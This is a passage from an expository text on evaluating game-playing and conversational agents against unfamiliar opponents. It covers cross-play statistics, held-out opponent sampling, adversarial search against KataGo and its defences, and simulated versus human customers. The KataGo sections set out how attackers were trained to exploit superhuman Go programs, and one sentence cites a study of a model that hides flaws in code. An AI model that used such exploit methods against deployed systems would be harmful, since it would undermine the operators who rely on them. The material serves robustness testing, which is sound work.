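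Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used such matrices for an early demonstration that agents overfit to the agents they train with. They called the effect joint policy correlation and measured it as the proportional loss

$$L=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal cells and $\bar O$ is the average of the others. Each cell is the combined reward of the two players, averaged over 100 episodes.

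The main game was laser tag. Two agents move around a small map. Each sees only the area near it and earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In a second game, the agents gather apples and cannot tag each other. In a third, both agents score once both have reached their destinations.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
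| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The 62.5% is the published figure. The two averages in that row give 60.7%.)

The agents in each row used the same algorithm on the same map, so only the other agent was new. The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as more of the game was out of each agent's sight on larger maps. The loss almost vanished in the other two games, presumably because an agent collecting apples or walking to a destination can do the same thing whoever else is there.

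The formula works only when rewards can't be negative and zero is a meaningful baseline. If one player's gain is the other's loss, the combined reward is always zero, so the formula can't measure a loss. Even with positive rewards, the percentage depends on the scoring. If the game gave every player an extra 10 points regardless of how they played, the loss on the small2 map would drop from 34% to 21% with no change in anyone's play.

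The average of the off-diagonal cells can also be a score that no pair gets. Suppose three of six runs settle on one convention and three on another, and that pairs score 30 if they share a convention and 0 if they don't. The off-diagonal average is 12 and the loss is 60%, but no pair scores near 12. The full matrix would show the two groups as separate blocks.

Partners that differ from an agent only in their random seed are an easier test than partners trained by other methods, so a small drop in score with them is weak evidence that the agent can play well with unfamiliar partners.

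A small loss can come from raising $\bar O$ or from lowering $\bar D$, so it helps to report both. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of earlier policies, a method related to policy-space response oracles, the loss on the small4 map fell from 71.7% to 15.0%. This was mostly because the score with unfamiliar agents, $\bar O$, rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score with familiar ones, $\bar D$, fell only from 20.15 to 18.72.

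### Capture the flag with five strangers

A 2026 study measured the gap using opponents that other people had designed. The study was set in a contest at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in which two teams of three vehicles play a maritime version of capture the flag. Each team has ten minutes to take the other's flag and carry it back to a corner of its own territory.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, first tried reinforcement learning for this game, but it did no better than hand-written strategies, so they turned to improving the hand-written code. Each policy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. A language model reads a program and its results against each opponent, then writes a new version. A simulator plays the new version against a pool of opponents. The language model then rewrites the programs that score well. Each run began with four hand-written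 programs and lasted 400 iterations.

Li and colleagues used two existing systems of this kind, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, as baselines for their system, FAMOU. Whenever a program becomes the new champion in FAMOU, it joins the pool of opponents with a high weight, so later programs have to beat it as well as the original opponents. The baselines don't add their own best programs to the pool.

FAMOU also finds the opponent that the champion beats least often and doubles that opponent's weight. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest would go from 20% to 40% of the score and the others from 20% to 15% each. Finally, FAMOU uses a quick score from three games per opponent for rough sorting, then confirms its champions with a more accurate score from 20 games per opponent.

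The final test used ten opponents and 20 games against each. Five had been in the training pool: the contest platform's standard bot and four hand-written programs. The other five were also hand-written, but no method had trained against them. Li and colleagues ran every method three times with each of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. These are the average win rates:

| Method | Language model | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
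|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| FAMOU | Gemini | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

(Three of the seen win rates, in the second, fourth and fifth rows, follow from the published overall and unseen rates, since the two sets are the same size.)

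Anyone who tested only against the training opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek, which lost about two-thirds of its games against unseen opponents. Harder opponents probably don't explain the losses, assuming the paper's rough strength ratings for the two groups are on the same scale. The four hand-written training opponents average 0.93 and the five unseen ones 0.79.

The gap is a bad way to choose a method, because a weak program's win rate has less room to fall. ShinkaEvolve with Gemini has a smaller gap than FAMOU with Gemini, but it wins 34% of its games against unknown opponents, while FAMOU wins 53%. ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek has the largest gap in the table, but also the highest win rate against unknown opponents of the four baseline rows. The win rate against unknown opponents is the better guide to which program to release, and the gap is useful for judging how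 far to trust a score from training.

With DeepSeek, FAMOU's advantage over ShinkaEvolve against unknown opponents is 0.275. The standard deviations across the three runs are 0.072 and 0.054, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to luck in training. However, FAMOU used more computing, because both methods ran for the same number of iterations and FAMOU plays extra games in each run. The contest results are some outside evidence, since a FAMOU program came first in the round-robin on physical vehicles and third in simulation.

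It is much less clear which of the three changes helped. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini and a combined score weighted 70% on win rate and 30% on winning margin. The full system scored 0.521, compared with 0.450 without the added champions, 0.424 without the extra weight on the hardest opponent and 0.385 without the longer evaluations. Removing all three gave 0.432, which is higher than removing only the extra weight or only the longer evaluations. Each score comes from a single run, and most of the differences between them are smaller than the standard deviation of the full system's score across runs, which was 0.108.

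There is a separate argument for the longer evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the rank correlation between scores from three games and scores from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies a sample of about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.6, but even then three games would be a poor way to pick a champion.

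### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

Five unknown opponents is a small sample. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark with a larger population of 43 programs, or bots, from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds. Some bots are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. Others look for patterns in the opponent's past moves and try not to leave patterns of their own.

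The benchmark has two scores. Population return is the average number of points won per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43. Within-population exploitability is the most that any of the bots wins from the player:

$$E_P(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in P}\,[-U(\pi,\theta)],$$

where $P$ is the population of bots. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, this is the worst opponent's score with the sign reversed. Subtracting it from population return gives an aggregate score.

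| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (won the second competition) | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder (won the first) | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL (a trained agent) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

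Either score alone would be misleading. Phasenbott has one of the highest population returns, but some bot in the population wins more than 100 points a match against it. Random play is close to unexploitable but earns nothing. The aggregate score weights return and exploitability equally, a judgement that Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge could change with the setting.

In theory nobody can exploit random play, so the 9.31 should be zero. A random player's total over 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 26 points. Averages over 50 matches would then have a standard deviation of about 3.7, and the largest of 43 such averages would be around 8 by luck alone. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the 9.31 partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

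The larger error is in the other direction, because a bot population contains only the attacks its programmers thought of. To measure how much the population missed, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot and recorded the most that any of them won. Averaged over the bots, the best learned attacker won 420.3 points and the best attacker in the population won 316.1, or about 75% as much. The learned figure is a lower bound, since a better learner might win more. A low within-population score is therefore weak evidence about how a bot would do against an opponent outside the population, though it is good evidence about the 43 opponents in it.

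PopRL trained against all 43 bots, so its 258 in the table is a score against known opponents. Scores against unknown opponents can be much lower. In another experiment, a learning agent won about 220 points per match when it trained against the whole population, but only 120 to 130 when it trained on 33 bots and was tested on the other ten. The researchers repeated this with 50 different choices of the ten, so the drop doesn't depend on one unlucky split. The agent still won more than half as much against unfamiliar bots, which suggests that many bots share weaknesses.

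A separate test showed that some of the difficulty lies in predicting the moves of unfamiliar bots. A neural network learned to predict the bots' next moves from games among 30 of them, and it was right 69% of the time in new games between those bots. Accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points when it predicted one of them playing against an unfamiliar bot, and by about 11 when the bot it had to predict was itself unfamiliar.

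### General skill and opponent-specific effects

An agent may score badly against a held-out opponent because it is a weak agent, because the opponent is hard for everyone, or because this particular agent is bad at dealing with this particular opponent. A table of results for several agents against the same opponents makes it possible to separate the three. Each cell splits into

$$U_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}.$$

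The overall average is $\mu$. The agent's general skill, $a_i$, is its row average minus $\mu$, and the opponent's generosity, $b_j$, is its column average minus $\mu$. The remainder is the interaction $c_{ij}$, which is specific to the pairing.

For the bargaining table, the overall average is 3.2. General skill is −1.9 for Trusting, 2.1 for Testing and −0.2 for Guarded, and the interactions are:

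| Policy | Cooperator | Haggler | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 4.9 | 1.6 | −6.4 |
| Testing | −1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Guarded | −3.8 | −1.1 | 4.9 |

General skill accounts for about 10% of the variation in the table, the generosity of the types for 47%, and the interaction between policy and type for 44%. Testing is the best policy overall, but knowing that is much less useful than knowing which opponents the program will face. If the interactions were all zero, the same policy would be best against every type, and the mix of types would not affect the choice.

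Measured interactions always include some noise, because every cell is an average over a limited number of games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests 12 language models on 50 games. Its table is models by games rather than agents by opponents, but the arithmetic is the same. The variance of the raw interactions was 0.48, and estimation noise accounted for 0.22 of it. The corrected interaction variance was about a third of the variance in the models' general skill. Leaving out a single model raised that ratio to about two-thirds, so the ratio depends on which models are included as much as on the games.

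*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge et al., 2026) reports a similar check on a cross-play matrix between successive versions of a model that hides flaws in code and a model that looks for them. With 120 attempts in each cell, the interaction variance was six times what sampling noise would produce. The paper rejects the shortcut of counting pairs of agents where each does better than the other against some opponent. With noisy cells, nearly every pair qualifies, and the count was no higher than in shuffled data.

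In a zero-sum game where all the players play one another, a player's skill is its average result against the field. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls the difference between two players' skills the transitive part of their result and the rest the cyclic part. In plain rock-paper-scissors, all three moves average zero, so the whole game is cyclic. Elo ratings use only the transitive part. For win rates, *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) uses the log-odds in this calculation, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability of winning, and describes an extended version of Elo that adds a few numbers per player to capture cycles.

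A remainder does not prove that there are cycles, however. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) points out that real games can be transitive without being additive. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A also beats C 75% of the time. The order is clear, but an additive model multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, so it expects A to beat C 90% of the time. The mismatch is counted in the "cyclic" part even though there is no cycle.

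Measured skill also depends on which other agents are in the table. If rock is entered twice in a tournament with paper and scissors, paper comes first with an average of 0.25 and scissors comes last, although the game is the same. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a method called Nash averaging to prevent this. It treats the table itself as a game and weights the entrants by an equilibrium of that game, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. The two copies of rock then get a sixth each, paper and scissors get a third each, and all of them score zero. Nash averaging prevents duplicates from distorting the scores, but it does not estimate how common each type is in the hidden population, and it can give no weight to a weak type that an agent will meet often.

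Chance also affects the outcomes of single games. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) splits the variance of individual outcomes into skill, chance and a remainder. In a simple version of one of the paper's examples, each player has the number 1 or 2 and the higher number wins, except that a coin decides half of all games. If the numbers are random, skill explains only a sixth of the variance in single games. Yet a player with a 2 beats a player with a 1 three-quarters of the time, an advantage that becomes obvious over a hundred games.

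### Twenty games against five opponents

The run-to-run variation in the capture-the-flag study measures how much the results change when the researchers repeat the training, but not how much they would change with a different set of five strangers. The uncertainty from the choice of strangers is often larger, and it's easy to leave out.

Suppose an agent plays 20 games against each of five held-out opponents and wins 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10% of them. Its average win rate is 0.60. If the 100 games are the sample, the standard error is

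$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}=0.049,$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. If the five opponents are the sample, the calculation uses five numbers. Their standard deviation is 0.414, so the standard error is

$$\frac{0.414}{\sqrt5}=0.185.$$

With only five observations, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to beyond 1, so we learn almost nothing from the test about the average win rate against the population these opponents came from.

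Both figures can be right. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that they answer different questions, and that the larger one applies when the population of interest includes groups that are not in the sample. That is the case here if the five opponents stand in for a hidden population, because the opponents are then the sample. If the agent will only ever meet these five, the games are the sample and the smaller figure, 0.049, is the closer one. It is still too large, because with exactly 20 games for each opponent the standard error is 0.032.

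*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for language-model tests in which questions come in related groups. Its formula takes the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results from the same group:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unclustered}}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is result $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $n$ is the total number of results. With opponents as the groups, the example gives 0.166. The formula divides by the number of opponents, while the calculation above divides by one less than that. With only five opponents the difference is noticeable, and the larger figure is safer.

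More games against the same opponents hardly help. With $m$ opponents and $k$ games against each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true win rates across opponents and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single game against a given opponent. The example implies values of about 0.166 and 0.108. Extra games shrink only the second term, while extra opponents shrink both:

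| Opponents | Games against each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.052 |

Playing fifty times as many games against the same five opponents reduces the error by less than 2%, while spreading the original 100 games over 100 opponents reduces it by more than two-thirds. This holds only if the opponents are independent draws from the population of interest.

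Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one if both play the same opponents. Pahwa and colleagues call a difference between scores on two different test sets "uninterpretable". With a shared set, developers can calculate the difference for each opponent. Suppose a second agent wins 85%, 80%, 75%, 10% and 0% of its games against the five opponents, and a third wins 50% against each. Both average 0.50, which is 0.10 behind the first agent. The second agent trails by exactly 0.10 against every opponent, so the first is probably better against others like them too. The third agent is far behind against three opponents and far ahead against two, and the standard error of the difference is again 0.185. This comparison is uncertain because which agent is better depends on the opponent, and only testing against more opponents can resolve it.

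Even when programs face the same opponents, too few games can make a comparison unreliable. This is probably what went wrong with the three-game scores in capture the flag, where the remaining noise was mostly luck in individual games. If two programs have true win rates of 0.60 and 0.65, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.18 after 15 games each, and still 0.07 after 100 games each.

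One game per opponent is also too few to show which opponents beat the agent. A team that can run only a limited number of games can play the first ones against as many different opponents as it can find, then use the rest for new games against the few opponents the agent scored lowest against.

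## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

A developer can train a new opponent solely to beat the finished agent, as researchers did with the rock-paper-scissors bots, instead of relying on the opponents in a test set.

The two methods produce different kinds of number. A test set gives an average, or a minimum, over the opponents in it. A search gives a lower bound on exploitability, the amount that the best possible counter wins beyond equilibrium play. No opponent that the search finds can do better than the best counter, so if it finds an opponent $\hat\theta$,

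$$\varepsilon(\pi)\ \ge\ -U(\pi,\hat\theta)-v,$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the policy's exploitability and $v$ is the game's value to the opponent. The agent can lose at least this much, and perhaps a lot more.

### Small games, where the answer is exact

In a small game, a computer can find the best counter by working through every situation. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, has only 936 distinguishable decision points. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) made 12 flawed players for this game by distorting an equilibrium strategy, then calculated exactly how much each could lose, which ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand.

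The most exploitable of the 12 is a reckless raiser. It would lose 1.26 a hand to its best counter, but it lost only about 0.02 a hand to the equilibrium strategy, which is probably noise. Caen and colleagues had distorted only the choices that the equilibrium strategy makes at random, and an equilibrium opponent earns the same whichever of those options the other player picks. A test against an equilibrium opponent would therefore have missed the flaw.

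A learning opponent finds more. StratFormer, an agent that Caen and colleagues trained to adapt to its opponent during play, won 0.84 a hand from the raiser, about two-thirds of the exact maximum. But it lost 0.17 a hand to a player who calls too often, against whom the best counter would have won 0.23. An attacker trained only against that player would probably do better, since StratFormer had to cope with many opponents. But in a game too large for the exact calculation, nobody could tell from the 0.17 loss that the player had a weakness.

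### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

In larger games, developers have to train an opponent to beat the agent. They freeze the agent so that it can't learn, let a new opponent play it many times, and reward the opponent only for winning. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen, 2019) uses an early version of this method. It treats the score of a separately trained "evaluation policy" as a noisy measure of the agent's robustness.

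The best-known search of this kind targeted KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Its strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the positions it examines before each move. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states, too many for an exact calculation.

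In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The attacker began as a random network and would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played an early version of KataGo. It moved on to later versions and deeper search whenever its win rate passed a threshold. When planning its moves, the attacker queried KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would.

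Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on one graphics processor (GPU), 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

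They ran the search again on the patched version, and the second attacker used a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. If a win counts 1, a loss counts −1, and the players share the two colours evenly, the value of the game is zero. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

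KataGo improved only slowly against the attacker as it searched more. The attacker won 41 of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 36 of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A later estimate is 10%. The amount of computing matters because anyone can beat an agent by training a stronger one for longer. To check that the attacker had found a specific weakness, one of the researchers, a novice at Go and far weaker than KataGo, played the attacker and won both games, as the records in *Human games* show.

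### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker's win rate fell sharply, and it won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, even when that network used only 32 visits per move. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks with more than twice as much defensive training.

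The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. About 18% of the program's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. Training the attacker took 18 times as much computing as training the program.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which can work poorly when a ring is large.

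| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
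| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 47% and 75% figures are lower bounds from different attackers, and the later attackers may have been better. The rise therefore does not mean that KataGo got worse as its defensive training continued.

Most of the 467% reflects how little training the transformer had, only 563 GPU days, so the figure makes the transformer look more successful than it was. Adapting the original attacker for this test took about 410 GPU days, less than the transformer's own training.

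All the attackers in the table use some form of the ring. Another attacker, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, exploits an unrelated flaw. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture.

An attack that stays the same is easy to defend against, as the 0.08% shows. Tseng and colleagues found no defence that held up once the attacker could train again, although the defences made attacks harder. Defence also weakened ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 network beat the program from the nine rounds in 66% of games.

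### When a search fails

If a search finds no opponent that beats the agent, the agent may still have weaknesses that a different method or budget could reveal. In the nine rounds, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat. The final attacker beat all of those programs, so the earlier searches had missed weaknesses that were already there.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker from a different starting point against the final program from the nine rounds. After 1,401 GPU days, it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while the last attacker of the series won 59% at the same setting. A team that had run only the search from the different starting point would have wrongly concluded that the program was hard to beat.

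In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, KataGo's developer gives a reason to expect such misses. Ring positions vary enormously and are rare in self-play, so KataGo handles many of them badly. An attacker settles on one or two flaws "somewhat arbitrarily", and its training doesn't push it to find the rest once it is winning. A team that wants a list of flaws therefore needs many searches from different starting points, or a kind of search that takes less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks directly for situations in which the agent goes wrong, without training an opponent.

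Developers can report the result using Tseng and colleagues' definition of robustness, which is the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games against the agent. A successful search puts an upper limit on this amount, but a failed search doesn't set a lower limit because a more efficient method may exist. For a 50% win rate, the amount can't exceed the computing used to train the agent itself, because anyone who repeats the training gets an equal opponent. A failed search is more informative if the same method, with the same amount of computing, beats an earlier version of the agent with a known flaw.

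### What has changed since 2024

The win rates in the table predate KataGo's transformer-based networks, which were released in the summer of 2026 according to *Transformers are here* (2026), a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Tseng and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether the new networks are vulnerable. Their own transformer lost to the ring attack, but it was a much weaker program.

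*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu et al., 2025) reported that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper measured this on 24 game records from the original attacker, without training a new one. KataGo's first defence also did well against the old attacker, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

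Work outside Go has found similar results. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training an attacking and a defending language model together cut the success rate of one separate attack method from 45.0% to 7.2%, and of another from 61.6% to 25.3%. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations of attack and defence on a driving robot and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, and some failures persisted throughout, though there was only one run per robot.

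### Whether anyone will play like the attacker

One objection is that the agent will never meet an opponent that behaves like a trained attacker. No sensible Go player would choose the ring strategy, which loses to novices. The trained attacker also did poorly with this strategy against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

People did much better with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones. Others have since used the attack against several top programs.

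By contrast, the best human players still need help to beat KataGo in ordinary play. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin before a match in July 2026 as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". With a two-stone head start, Shin lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The comparison with Pelrine is rough because the versions of KataGo differed, but the gap is large: Shin started two stones ahead and Pelrine started nine behind. Testing against the world's strongest player would not have revealed a weakness that a weaker player could exploit.

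Not every attack spreads this way. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack on the December 2023 network that is hard for people to learn and must be played more precisely the more the program searches.

### Weighting the worst opponent or the average

A tester should give the worst opponent found a lot of weight when opponents gain from the agent's losses, can practise on the agent or a copy of it, and can pass on what works. A bargaining program on public sale meets all three conditions. If a trick against Trusting costs 5,000 to find and earns 10 per deal, the search pays for itself after 500 deals, and the next person to hear of the trick pays almost nothing. The worst case also matters when a single loss could ruin the owner, even if attacks are rare.

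The average score over a realistic mix of other agents is the better measure when those agents gain nothing from the agent's failures, as with most drivers on a road or colleagues on a shared task. In cooperative settings, searching for the partner that produces the lowest score is nearly useless, because the search will find one that refuses to do anything. Searching for the partner that gives the agent the highest regret avoids this, because a better policy could have worked with that partner.

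Between these cases, the tester can calculate how common attackers must be before the choice of policy changes. Let $D$ be one policy's advantage in average score, and $P$ the other's advantage when each faces the worst opponent found for it. The second policy is better once attackers exceed a share

$$x^*=\frac{D}{D+P}$$

of all opponents. For Trusting and Testing, this is the threshold of about 6.3% for exploiters who replace the other two types in proportion.

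The same formula applies to the Go results. Suppose the ordinary opponents are copies of the undefended 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The undefended network wins 50% of games against them, and the defended program from the nine rounds wins 34%. Against the attackers in the table, the undefended network wins 3% and the defended program wins 41%. So $D=0.16$, $P=0.38$, and the defended program is better only if attackers make up more than about 30% of opponents. If the ordinary opponents are people, both programs win nearly every game, so $D$ is close to zero and even a small share of attackers justifies the defence. The threshold is only an estimate, since a better search could lower either program's worst score.

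## Checking simulated opponents against real people

Many projects train and test an agent only against programs, although its opponents in use will all be people. Developers of a customer-service agent, for instance, often have a language model play the customers. The observed population is simulated, while the hidden population is human. This hidden population is easier to study than most, because developers can ask some real people to try the agent before release. They can then count specific behaviours in both populations, or train a classifier to tell them apart.

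### Counting behaviours

To count behaviours, developers need a list of things that software can recognise in a conversation, such as very short messages or expressions of doubt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compare each pair of rates with a formula called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If simulated users show behaviour $m$ at rate $M_m$ and people show it at rate $H_m$, the score is

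$$\mathrm{Dice}_m=100\times\frac{2\min(M_m,H_m)}{M_m+H_m}.$$

A behaviour scores 100 if both populations show it at the same rate and 0 if only one shows it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played a customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. This gives a score of $100\times2/30$, or 6.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6.

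The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A behaviour that is twice as common in one population as in the other scores 66.7 whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 0.2% and 0.1%. This helps developers notice differences in rare behaviours, but the scores for those behaviours are very noisy, because a rate of 0.1% in a few hundred conversations depends on one or two people.

The formula also compares averages, which can hide the mix of types. Suppose a third of real customers write only short messages and the rest never write short ones. A simulator in which every customer writes a short message a third of the time would score 100, although it contains neither type.

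### Customers who make the task easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied the formula to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop, looking up and changing records while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do it, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

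The User-Sim Index combines the results into one number from 0 to 100, the plain average of six scores. Four come from the Dice formula and cover communication style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds at similar rates with simulators and with people, and whether the simulators rate the agent as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100. Communication style was the weakest area, with no model scoring above 60.8, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

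The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when real people played the customer. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, completing up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers tended to give names, codes and order numbers at the start, and they rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. In one request to return an air purifier, the person took eight turns and gave details only when asked, while GPT-4o took three turns.

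Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following role instructions, since the models' index scores were also fairly low. A simulator that lowers the agent's success rate is therefore not necessarily more realistic, though it can be. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which user models trained on real conversations also lowered assistants' scores, and it attributes that drop to greater realism.

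Even a matching average can be misleading if the simulator is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues check for this with a calibration error that they adapted from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. They sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

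where $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people.

The earlier study shows why the groups matter. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, on which an agent had succeeded 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time with simulated users. The agent's average success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%, close to the 50% average with simulated users, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks at the 60% level.

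Part of that error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They assigned each task's level from only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Some of the "0%" tasks would have produced successes with simulated users too, given more runs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all the simulators. They also report a calibration error of 8.1 points between groups of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, with an error of 8.6, but its index score was only 61.9. A simulator can therefore lead to about the right success rates while behaving quite unlike a customer, so developers should look at the measure that fits their purpose rather than the index alone.

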